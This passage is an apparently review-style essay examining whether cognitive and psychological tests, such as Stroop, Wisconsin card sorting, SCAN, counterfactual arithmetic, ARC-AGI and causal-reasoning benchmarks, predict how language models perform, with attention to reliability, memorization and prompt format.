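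The baseline was also weak. Hou and colleagues scaled the scores by how much family averages differ, so always guessing the overall average would give an error of roughly 1 for a family average and somewhat more for individual models. An error above 1.5 suggests that the main component predicts new families poorly. This component rises with model size, as the general factor in benchmarks does, but it accounts for only 39% of the variance, compared with nearly 80% in Ruan and colleagues' benchmark data. Laboratory tasks have less in common with one another than benchmarks do. They could therefore capture information that a general index lacks, but some of it may only reflect how models handle unusual formats.

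### What the text versions leave out

No one gave the text versions to people, so the change of format may explain part of every gap between people and models. In the word-list task, an extreme case, people hear 16 words, recall about seven at first, and improve with repetition. The list stayed in the models' input, and they recalled 13.5 words on the first try and didn't improve. Their scores reflect copying from the input rather than episodic memory.

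Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that models did better on a text version of Raven's matrices than on the picture version, while people did worse. Raven's matrices test abstract reasoning by having people work out the missing part of a pattern. In an earlier study, people solved 81% of the picture version, but nine people who tried a text version solved about 44%. The two versions used different items, so the drop is only a rough guide to how format affects people. Still, researchers who use a text version clearly can't rely on the human research behind the original test.

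CogBattery also leaves out closed models, which include the strongest ones, and 51 of its 54 models answered without reasoning first. Hou and colleagues did not check whether the published test materials were in the models' training data. The most important limit for forecasting is that the study tests only whether one laboratory task in the battery predicts another in a new model family. It does not test whether the tasks predict benchmark scores or performance at real work.

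### The reliability paradox

Laboratory tasks have a known weakness as predictors even for people. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2018) examined seven classic tasks, including Stroop and flanker, by testing the same people twice. Test-retest reliability, the correlation between the two sets of scores, ranged from 0 to 0.82 and was low for most of the tasks. This was surprising because experimenters value these tasks for consistently producing the same average result.

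The two facts have the same cause. An effect is easy to replicate when nearly everyone shows it to a similar degree, but a test can rank people only if they differ. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance of measurement error).

Suppose conflict slows people's Stroop answers by 50 milliseconds on average. The true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds. The average from a sample of 100 people would be accurate to within about 4 milliseconds, so every study would find the effect. But the reliability would be 100 / (100 + 225), or 0.31. If another task had the same reliability and the two true effects correlated 0.60, the observed correlation would be only about 0.18.

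Better statistics can recover some of the lost reliability. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* reanalyzed a set of these tasks with statistical models that estimate individual differences and measurement noise together. Conventional measures had suggested poor reliability, but the new estimates were good to excellent for almost all the tasks.

The paradox is much less of a problem in CogBattery, because language models differ from one another far more than healthy adults do. Hou and colleagues also based their forecasts on overall performance on each task, which is usually more reliable than a difference between two conditions. Reliability was between 0.87 and 1.00 for 12 of the 13 tasks and 0.52 for betting. Noisy scores therefore can't explain why digit span and n-back, both working-memory tasks, had a correlation of only 0.08 among the models, compared with 0.32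 among people.

The problem could return for a buyer who compares a few strong models, because their true scores may be close together while the measurement error stays the same. If the variance in true scores fell to a twentieth of its original value, a reliability of 0.95 would drop to about 0.49. The figures for CogBattery also come from comparing parts or versions of a test, so they leave out other kinds of error, such as changes in score when the instructions are reworded.

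### Rewording the instructions

*A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called CognitivEval to deal with that kind of error. GPT-4o rewrites a task's instructions in three ways, and the system combines each version with ten layouts that differ in punctuation, spacing and capital letters. The tester then averages the tested model's results over all 30 prompts. CognitivEval also records the probability the model gives to the right answer, which can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in accuracy scores. In the flanker task, for example, models gave correct answers a lower probability when the neighboring letters conflicted with the center one.

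De Langis and colleagues used the system to test six open-weight models on five tasks. One was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to measure cognitive flexibility. The cards differ in the color, shape and number of their symbols. The test-taker sorts them by a hidden rule, learns after each card only whether the choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes.

In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, published a year later, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same six models new prompts for this test. One followed the instructions that people get, another added a simple strategy, and a third also organized the text under headings. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the models.

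| Model | Human instructions | With strategy | With strategy and headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

With the human instructions, the four models score nearly the same. When the instructions include a strategy and headings, the models' scores range from 0.20 to 0.52. Healthy adults get about 77% right. The ranking of the models depends on how much help the instructions give, and averaging over paraphrases can't show how much they should give, though it does remove the accidental effects of wording.

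The types of error changed even more. In the 2025 version, 31% to 50% of the models' answers followed the previous rule after it had changed, the classic sign of inflexibility. In the 2026 version with human instructions, only 2% to 9% did, and most errors fitted neither the old rule nor the new one. The first pattern suggests that models cling to a rule, and the second that they never find one. Someone forecasting how a model will handle a change of plan at work would draw different conclusions from the two, even though the same team had tested the same models. (The two versions may also have counted errors differently.)

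The 2026 study also tested whether working memory correlates with other abilities in models, as it does in people. The six models matched or exceeded typical human scores on most working-memory tasks, but they got only 40% to 60% of the conflicting flanker items right, compared with 93% to 96% for people. Working-memory scores did not predict which models did better on flanker or card sorting. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result agrees with CogBattery's.

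A version of Llama 3.1 8B that reasons before answering got 91% of the conflicting flanker items right, compared with 47% for the original, though it wrote hundreds of tokens to identify one letter. It did no better than the original on card sorting, even though psychologists use both tasks to measure executive function. Results for models that answer directly may therefore be a poor guide to current models, most of which reason first.

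### Correlations with benchmarks and games

A few studies relate cognitive tests to other kinds of outcomes. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 cognitive tests with a set of dialogue games and two ordinary benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. The games include Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain other words, and Private/Shared, in which a model playing a customer must keep track of what a service agent already knows.

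The study covered eight open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Momentè and colleagues measured agreement between tests with Kendall's tau, which is the share of all model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last row of the table is IFEval, an ordinary benchmark of how precisely a model follows instructions. Asterisks mark statistically significant correlations.

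| Test | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with Private/Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.93* | 0.33 |
| Pragmatics (irony, hints, metaphor) | 0.93* | 0.33 |
| Working memory (3-back) | 0.50 | 0.62* |
| Emotional intelligence | 0.36 | 0.98* |
| Theory of mind | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive flexibility | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| IFEval | 0.64* | 0.69* |

Momentè and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters for both benchmarks and games, while working memory and emotional intelligence matter more for games. They call the analysis speculative, and eight models can't support a stronger claim. If two tests rank 23 of the 28 possible pairs of models in the same order and five in the opposite order, Kendall's tau is 18/28, or 0.64, which counts as significant here. If they rank 22 pairs in the same order, tau is 0.57, which doesn't. One pair of models can therefore determine whether an ability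 seems to matter. The difference between the working-memory test's correlations with Private/Shared and MMLU is equivalent to about two pairs changing order.

The study also calculated 77 correlations between the cognitive tests and these outcomes. With a 5% threshold, about four would be expected to be significant by chance even if no test were related to any outcome. The correlation of 0.98 is too high to dismiss as chance, but it concerns one game, and the same test's correlation with another game was 0.62.

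Answer format could explain part of the pattern. The tests of logic and pragmatics were multiple-choice, like the two benchmarks, while the tests of working memory and emotional intelligence required written answers, like the games. Format can't explain all of it, because a causal-reasoning test with written answers also had a correlation of 0.86 with BIG-Bench Hard.

The study's closest comparison between the two kinds of test comes from IFEval. IFEval correlated significantly with all five games, at 0.62 to 0.76, even though Momentè and colleagues included only models that scored above 70% on it, which tends to weaken its correlations. It correlated with Private/Shared slightly more strongly than working memory did, and less strongly than emotional intelligence did. Perhaps the 3-back test partly measures the same thing as IFEval, since it requires a model to apply an unusual instruction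 over many turns. Eight models are too few to test the cognitive tests for incremental validity, that is, whether adding them to IFEval and the other benchmarks improves prediction.

A useful new test would need to distinguish between models with similar benchmark scores, and games can do this. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B scored similarly on the two benchmarks but very differently on several games. It is not yet known whether such differences predict anything outside the games.

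Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models, including closed ones such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They combined results from Raven's matrices, card sorting and a search task that requires keeping track of opened boxes into one score, which correlated 0.86 (95% interval about 0.50 to 0.97) with the average of 11 benchmarks. They take this as evidence that their tests predict general capability, but a score that correlates this strongly with existing benchmarks usually adds little information beyond them.

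Performance on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated only 0.09 with the benchmark average but 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, a benchmark of colored-grid puzzles like those that Mitchell studied. A test like this could add a lot to a general index. But only six models had scores on both Raven's and ARC-AGI 2, so the interval runs from about 0.20 to 0.99, and the two tests are very similar. The other two pairings of a test with a benchmark chosen to need the same ability had weaker correlations, 0.43 for the search task and 0.24 for card sorting, and neither was significant.

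*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) has a design that would suit laboratory tasks better. It examines whether common-sense tests predict performance on separate tasks that should need the same skill, after accounting for model size, model family and scores on other benchmarks. It also forecasts results for model families left out of the fitting. The tests were uneven predictors of how well models understand implied meaning. Versions that other researchers had revised to fix flaws ranked the models in much the same order and predicted performance on the separate tasks hardly any better.

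## Tests of systematic generalization

Tests of systematic generalization check whether a system that knows certain words and rules can handle combinations of them that are new to it. These tests came out of a dispute about neural networks, whereas psychologists designed digit span and Stroop to study people.

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity. People work out each sentence from the words and their order rather than learning the two separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks learn associations rather than rules, so a network could learn one sentence and still fail on the other. Most new sentences and many new tasks combine familiar parts, so a good measure of systematicity should predict a lot about how a model handles them.

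### One command at a time

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned this idea into a test called SCAN, in which a network translates simple English commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, where "opposite left" means turning left twice to face backward. SCAN has 20,910 commands made from 13 words. They all follow the same few rules, so a network that has learned the rules can carry out commands that were not in its training data.

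Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of the recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and was then standard in machine translation. They held back different commands for testing.

| Commands held back | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

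The random test resembles an ordinary benchmark, and the networks' near-perfect score on it did not predict their failure with "jump". They were trained on "jump" only by itself and on "run", "walk" and "look" in every kind of combination, but they could not carry out "jump twice". "Turn left" was easier because the turning action also occurs in other training commands, such as "walk left". When Lake and Baroni added 32 combinations with "jump" to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 88.4%, which shows that the networks could learn to combine the word but needed examples of it in combinations.

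Lake and Baroni also trained a network to translate English into French, and included the sentence "I am daxy", with an invented adjective, in the training data. The network correctly translated only one of eight other sentences with "daxy", but all eight with "tired", which it had seen in 80 different constructions. This suggests that the failure on SCAN extends to translation, although eight sentences with one new word are very little evidence.

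Other researchers soon questioned the test. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalization. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) noted that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Lake and Baroni used a kind of training method they had proposed in the original paper. They gave a network a long series of small tasks in which the words kept changing their meanings, so memorizing them did not help. The trained network then combined new words about as systematically as people did. This is good evidence against the claim that neural networks cannot be systematic. A low score on such a test can therefore reflect how a network was trained rather than what its design allows, so results for the small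 networks of 2017 are a poor guide to current language models.

### Whether the tests agree

If systematicity is a single ability, different tests of it should rank models in roughly the same order. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, checked this with four datasets. SCAN and COGS contain program-generated sentences, while GeoQuery and Spider contain questions written by people, which the model must turn into database queries. Sun and colleagues divided the datasets into training and test data using eight strategies, such as holding back the longest examples for testing. They ranked six modeling approaches on each of the 18 resulting splits.

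The average agreement between two splits was only 0.22 on Kendall's tau, which means that they put about nine of the 15 pairs of approaches in the same order and six in opposite orders. When the researchers retrained the six approaches on the same split from different random starting points, agreement was 0.76, or about 13 pairs in the same order. Random variation in training therefore explains only part of the disagreement between splits. Of the 153 pairs of splits, only 10 reached an agreement of 0.7.

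The source of the sentences mattered at least as much as the kind of generalization. Agreement averaged 0.38 between different splits of the same dataset and 0.32 between splits made by the same strategy from different datasets. It averaged only 0.16 between splits that held back the longest examples of each dataset. Agreement was higher, at 0.54, among splits of the two human-written datasets.

The results also allow a small comparison between an ordinary test and a compositional one. GeoQuery's standard split holds back random examples, as an ordinary benchmark does, and its ranking of approaches agreed with those of two difficult compositional splits of Spider at 0.84 and 0.83. GeoQuery's compositional split, which holds back whole types of query, agreed with them at only 0.74 and 0.73. The difference is smaller than the effect of one pair of approaches swapping places, so it doesn't show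 that the ordinary test predicts better. But the compositional test had no visible advantage either, although it should be better suited to predicting another compositional test.

Sun and colleagues then replaced some of the familiar words with meaningless strings of letters. Models pretrained on large amounts of text became much less accurate, while models trained from scratch did about as well as before. The test had seemed to measure the ability to combine words, but it had also been measuring how familiar the words were.

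### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Familiarity is a bigger problem with large language models, because nobody can be sure what was in their training data. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) addressed this by changing the rules of tasks that models did well on, creating what they call counterfactual tasks. The same method still solves each task, but a memorized answer is now wrong.

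One of their tasks is adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and one carries at nine instead of ten. In 25 + 37, five plus seven is twelve, which is one nine and three ones, so one writes 3 and carries 1. Two plus three plus the carried 1 is 6, so the correct answer is 63, and a model that answers 62 has added in base 10.

| Model | Addition in base 10 | Addition in base 9 | Naming the next number in base 9 |
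|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 23.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100.0% | 6.6% | 77.0% |
| Claude | 99.8% | 0.2% | 47.5% |
| PaLM-2 | 98.7% | 2.2% | 53.5% |

The last column shows the results of a check on whether the model understood the changed rule. GPT-4 usually passed, so misunderstanding can't explain most of its errors. The results for Claude and PaLM-2 are harder to interpret because these models failed the check about half the time.

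Wu and colleagues used 11 tasks in all, including programming in a language that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The four models usually did better than chance on the changed versions but much worse than on the normal ones. They did better when the changed rule was fairly common. GPT-4 got 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 38.4% in base 11.

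The logic task provides some evidence that performance on individual problems can be predicted. The models had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, regardless of the facts. They were right more often when they judged more of the premises to be true, and when the correct answer matched their view of whether the conclusion was true. A forecaster can use such features to predict which problems a model will get wrong, much as ADeLe uses its atypicality scale.

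A low score on a counterfactual task doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it got 38.6% of the base-9 sums right with no examples and 88.4% after seeing 16 worked examples. The score without examples would have greatly underestimated the model's accuracy for a user who could supply some. The changed tasks may also be inherently harder. Wu and colleagues note that sums in base 9 have more digits on average than sums in base 10.

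Four models scored about the same on base-10 addition but differed on base-9 addition. On most of the tasks, though, the models that did best under normal rules also did best under changed ones, much as image classifiers' accuracy on familiar pictures predicts their accuracy on new ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that performance under normal rules can be a good indicator of performance under changed rules, and that traditional tests remain useful. One exception was a task about compass directions, where GPT-4 was the most accurate under normal conditions when it reasoned step by step, but also lost the most accuracy when the directions changed. Four models are too few to establish how strong the relationship is.

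### Changing names, numbers and stories

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made a smaller change, keeping the rules but altering the names and numbers. It turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and produced 50 versions of each. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o's drop was negligible.

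Adding an irrelevant detail to a problem lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65%. The drop was significant even for o1-preview, then one of the strongest models. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

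Mirzadeh and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data instead of reasoning logically. A pupil who has learned that every number in a word problem matters could make the same mistake with the kiwis and still reason well in other situations.

The effect of new names and numbers is also less general than it seemed. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that part of the study with 20 of the original models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contain larger numbers than the original questions, and when the researchers controlled for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight. This undermines the claim that all the models had the same weakness, although a real drop may not be significant,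 especially with only 100 original questions for comparison. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the problems with irrelevant details, and all their models had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Language models wrote new stories around the calculations in GSM8K questions, and people checked every problem. For example, a plague that infects people might become a rumor that spreads. The table gives the average drop in score from the original questions.

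| Change to the problem | Average drop in percentage points |
|---|---|
| New wording | 1.2 |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | 2.4 |
| New story | 4.0 |
| New story, names and numbers | 8.3 |

Models trained to reason at length did only slightly better than the others. But the size of these drops depends partly on how Singh and colleagues selected the problems. They discarded many new versions that three other models had all solved, which left a harder set. With the strictest selection, the average loss was about 28% of the original accuracy. Some new versions also require more work. In one version of a shopping problem, the customer spends all but $11 of $1,100, while in another she has 1% of her money left, which the solver must convert to $11.

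The same method produced a drop of about 5% on part of a 2022 benchmark, almost no drop on a 2024 benchmark, and no drop on a November 2025 benchmark. Memorization of parts of the older benchmarks could explain this pattern, but the three benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty.

Buyers need to know which kinds of alteration still cause failures. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, at five levels each. The stronger models of the four tested coped well with rewording, spelling mistakes and unusual formatting. Gemini 2.5 Flash also coped with irrelevant sentences, but GPT-4o-mini did not. All four models fell below 80% of their normal accuracy when the problem came with contradictory instructions, and all four usually calculated an answer when the question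 rested on an impossible premise. The drop under contradictory instructions is less clearly a failure of reasoning, because a user who writes "ignore" or "override" may mean it.

Newer models also have trouble with some changed premises. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and four other models open-ended questions about what would follow if some fact were different. All were far from perfect, although they did better on scientific and technical questions. Unlike adding in base 9, this task requires the model to trace a long chain of consequences with no simple calculation to check. Small models had larger drops in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025). When problems contradicted what the models had memorized, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

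Overall, changes in wording, names and formatting cause much less trouble for stronger models. Changed stories, impossible premises and conflicting instructions still caused errors in models from 2025, and long what-if questions caused errors in models from the first half of 2026. These studies did not test the leading models of late 2026.

### Memorization and ability

An altered benchmark can reveal memorization without measuring any general ability. Suppose that model A solves 95% of the original problems and 80% of the altered ones, while model B solves 75% of both. A's 15-point drop suggests that it memorized some of the originals, but A still does better on the altered problems, so choosing the model with the smaller drop would mean choosing the worse one. The score on altered problems is the better forecast for new problems of the same type. But it still measures only grade-school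 mathematics, so it may not predict legal reasoning any better than the original score did.

The drop is good evidence of memorization only if nothing else has changed. According to *MemoReason* (2026), many tests compare true passages with invented ones that also differ in questions, sentence structure or the position of the evidence. *MemoReason* keeps the task the same and changes only how familiar the people and things in it are. Researchers can also use such pairs to check whether a model's wrong answer about an invented case is the right answer to the real one, which would be direct evidence of recall. Researchers who alter false-belief stories need the same kind of control.

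Another solution is to generate problems from scratch, but this doesn't guarantee that the score measures reasoning either. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) used puzzles in which a model decides whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. A model that tends to answer yes can score well without finding a solution. The researchers therefore also required models that answered yes to give a solution, which a program checked.

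### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of tests meant to measure how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen. The first two versions consist of colored-grid puzzles like those Mitchell studied. The third version came out in March 2026, according to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. It consists of 135 small games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal themselves, and scoring takes into account how many actions they need. ARC Prize, the organization behind the series, tested about 500 members of the public on the games for comparison.

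These scores, from ARC Prize's *Results*, include the latest leading models and some others.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
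| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 17 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |

Scores on the games have risen very quickly since the spring, when GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The three leading models now have almost identical scores on all three tests, so a buyer can no longer use ARC-AGI to choose among them.

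Among the other models, a score on one version poorly predicts the score on the next. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 scored higher than both on the ARC-AGI-2 grids but got only 7.78% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Something other than the ability to infer rules from grids must therefore strongly affect the scores.

Part of the explanation is the software that connects a model to the games. The Decoder reports that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after every action. OpenAI ran the test with software that kept the reasoning and claimed a higher score than Claude Opus 5's. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with OpenAI's. The difference was larger when the model used little reasoning, with scores of 17.5%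 and 98.0%. ARC Prize now reports results from both setups. Comparing scores across setups can easily make a difference in software look like a difference in ability, so a forecast for real use should rely on scores from the setup that the user will have.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that the ARC-AGI-3 games and real-world tasks share the demands of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. ARC Prize's later report on GPT-6 Astra says that the games have fixed rules and a narrow format and do not represent the complexity of the real world. These statements can both be true, but neither establishes whether the shared demands are enough to make ARC-AGI scores predict performance at work, which is an empirical question.

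ARC-AGI seems to provide some information that a general index leaves out. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra came third on an index by the company Artificial Analysis, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. On ARC-AGI-2, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90.0%. A comparison of two models isn't enough to tell which ranking better predicts performance on other work.

None of these studies of SCAN, altered problems or ARC-AGI relates its scores to an outside task after controlling for a general index. For ARC-AGI-3, such a study would have to use the same software setup for every model and rely mostly on models below the top, because their scores still differ.

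## Causal-reasoning and theory-of-mind tests

A direct test of an ability helps predict behavior only if models that pass it also use the ability, without being told to, when a task requires it. A medical student may explain that correlation isn't causation and still recommend a drug because the patients who took it got better. Researchers have looked for this gap between passing a test and using the ability in causal reasoning and in theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to others.

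Researchers have found many cases in which a model passes a direct test of an ability but fails a task that requires it. The test may lack construct validity, meaning that models can pass it without having the ability, in which case a forecaster should ignore the score. Or the test may be sound, but the task may make further demands, such as noticing that the ability is needed. The score is then informative in situations where something else, such as clear instructions, meets those demands.

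### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. In an invented example, doctors treat 200 patients and give a new drug mostly to the severely ill.

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severely ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

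Association concerns what goes together. Patients who took the drug recovered less often, 50% against 70%.

Intervention concerns what would happen if someone changed something. If all 200 took the drug, one would expect 90 of the 100 mildly ill and 40 of the 100 severely ill to recover, or 65% overall. If nobody took it, the figure would be 55%. The drug therefore helps, provided that only severity affects both treatment and recovery.

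A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a severely ill patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Of 100 such patients, 40 would recover if they all took the drug and 30 if none did. If the drug never prevents a recovery, those 30 are among the 40, so the chance that this patient would have recovered anyway is 75%. The table alone can't show that the drug never prevents a recovery.

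### CLadder and its shortcuts

CLadder, a program Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, generates questions of all three kinds as short stories with yes-or-no answers. It combines a causal graph (a diagram of what affects what), a question type and a set of probabilities, and computes the answer from them (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, 2026). It can easily produce new questions, which a model can't have memorized.

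A model can still learn patterns in how the questions are generated. Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions and trained a random forest on superficial features, such as the question's length, its first two probabilities and whether it contains the word "increase". The forest answered 87% correctly. They also fine-tuned four open-weight models that had probably not been trained on CLadder. Their accuracy started at 52% to 64%, and all four passed 80% after 2,000 examples.

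| Predictor | All questions | Collider bias | Deterministic counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, surface features | 86.8% | 100.0% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 91.7% | 58.6% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 69.7% | 93.4% |

Clarke and colleagues conclude that recent models most likely do well because they learned such patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. As further evidence, they deleted the background and the causal graph from the questions, and the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities needed to work out the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 percentage points above chance. GPT-5.2 always got one question right, but nearly always got it wrong after they removed the word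 "hard" from "hard-working".

This is good evidence that a high CLadder score doesn't establish causal reasoning, but weaker evidence for the explanation. On collider-bias questions, which concern two causes of a common effect, the right answer is always that one cause doesn't affect the other. No pattern in CLadder is easier to learn, yet GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on these questions even with reasoning. The superficial features were useless on deterministic counterfactuals, but the reasoning models got about 90% of those right. The deletions are also hard to interpret. Comparing two probabilities is the correct method when a graph has no common cause, so a model that assumes there is none will often be right without seeing the graph.

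Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, a separate set of counterfactual questions, on which nine model configurations from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the 50% expected by chance. If this result holds up, CLadder scores don't predict scores even on a closely related test. But it is odd that GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning did no better than GPT-3.5, and the "one-word prompt" the researchers used may be partly responsible. The random forest trained on CLadder got 79.1% on CounterBench, which suggests that the two sets share some superficial patterns.

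### Corr2Cause after rewording

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a test with no stories or numbers. Each item lists all the correlations among two to six variables, assumes there are no hidden variables, and proposes a causal claim. The model has to decide whether the claim must be true. For example, suppose A and B each correlate with C but not with each other. C can't be their common cause or a link between them, since either would make A and B correlate. So A and B must both cause C, and the claim "A directly causes C" is valid. If A and B do correlate, but not once C is held constant, C could be their common cause or a link between them in either direction, so the claim doesn't follow.

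Only about 15% of the test claims are valid, so a model that always answers "invalid" gets about 85% right. Jin and colleagues therefore used F1, which combines the share of a model's "valid" answers that are correct with the share of valid claims it finds. On a scale from 0 to 100, random guessing scores 20, GPT-4 scored 29, and the best of the 17 models they tested scored 33.

They then tuned 17 models on about 200,000 examples and tested them on held-out items, first as written and then with the causal claim paraphrased or the variables renamed, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X.

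| Tuned model | Original items | Paraphrased | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT2-XL | 94.3 | 60.3 | 44.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.9 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| BERT-Large MNLI | 90.2 | 67.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |
| BERT-Base | 69.3 | 61.1 | 35.2 |

Paraphrasing and renaming don't affect the logic, so the original scores greatly overstated what the models had learned. They also poorly predicted which models would do best on the changed items. Across all 17 models, published scores on the original items correlate at −0.40 with those on the paraphrased items and at 0.38 with those on the renamed items. With only 17 models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Image classifiers that did well on familiar pictures usually did well on new ones too, but tuning on one generator's items seems to have removed that relationship here.

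All these models are small or old, and tuning on the test's format encourages shortcuts. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) did no tuning. They split each Corr2Cause item into fixed subquestions that follow the steps of a standard algorithm. Scores rose for five language models, and the method still worked when the researchers renamed variables or paraphrased the text. Those models could apparently do many of the steps but did not organize them without help.

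### Discovering causes by acting

In CLadder and Corr2Cause, the model gets all the evidence it needs, whereas a scientist or a software agent looking for the cause of a fault has to decide what evidence to collect.

Psychologists study causal reasoning in children with the blicket detector, a machine that lights up when certain objects ("blickets") are placed on it. Under an OR rule, any one blicket turns the machine on, while under an AND rule, all the blickets must be on it together. Testing objects one at a time identifies the blickets under the OR rule, but under the AND rule the machine stays off, so the child has to try combinations.

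GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the task into a text game and found that models did worse with AND rules, as human adults do. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave people and six models a version with four objects, two of which activated the machine. To succeed, they had to name the right objects and the right rule.

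| Player | Solved, AND rule | Solved, OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
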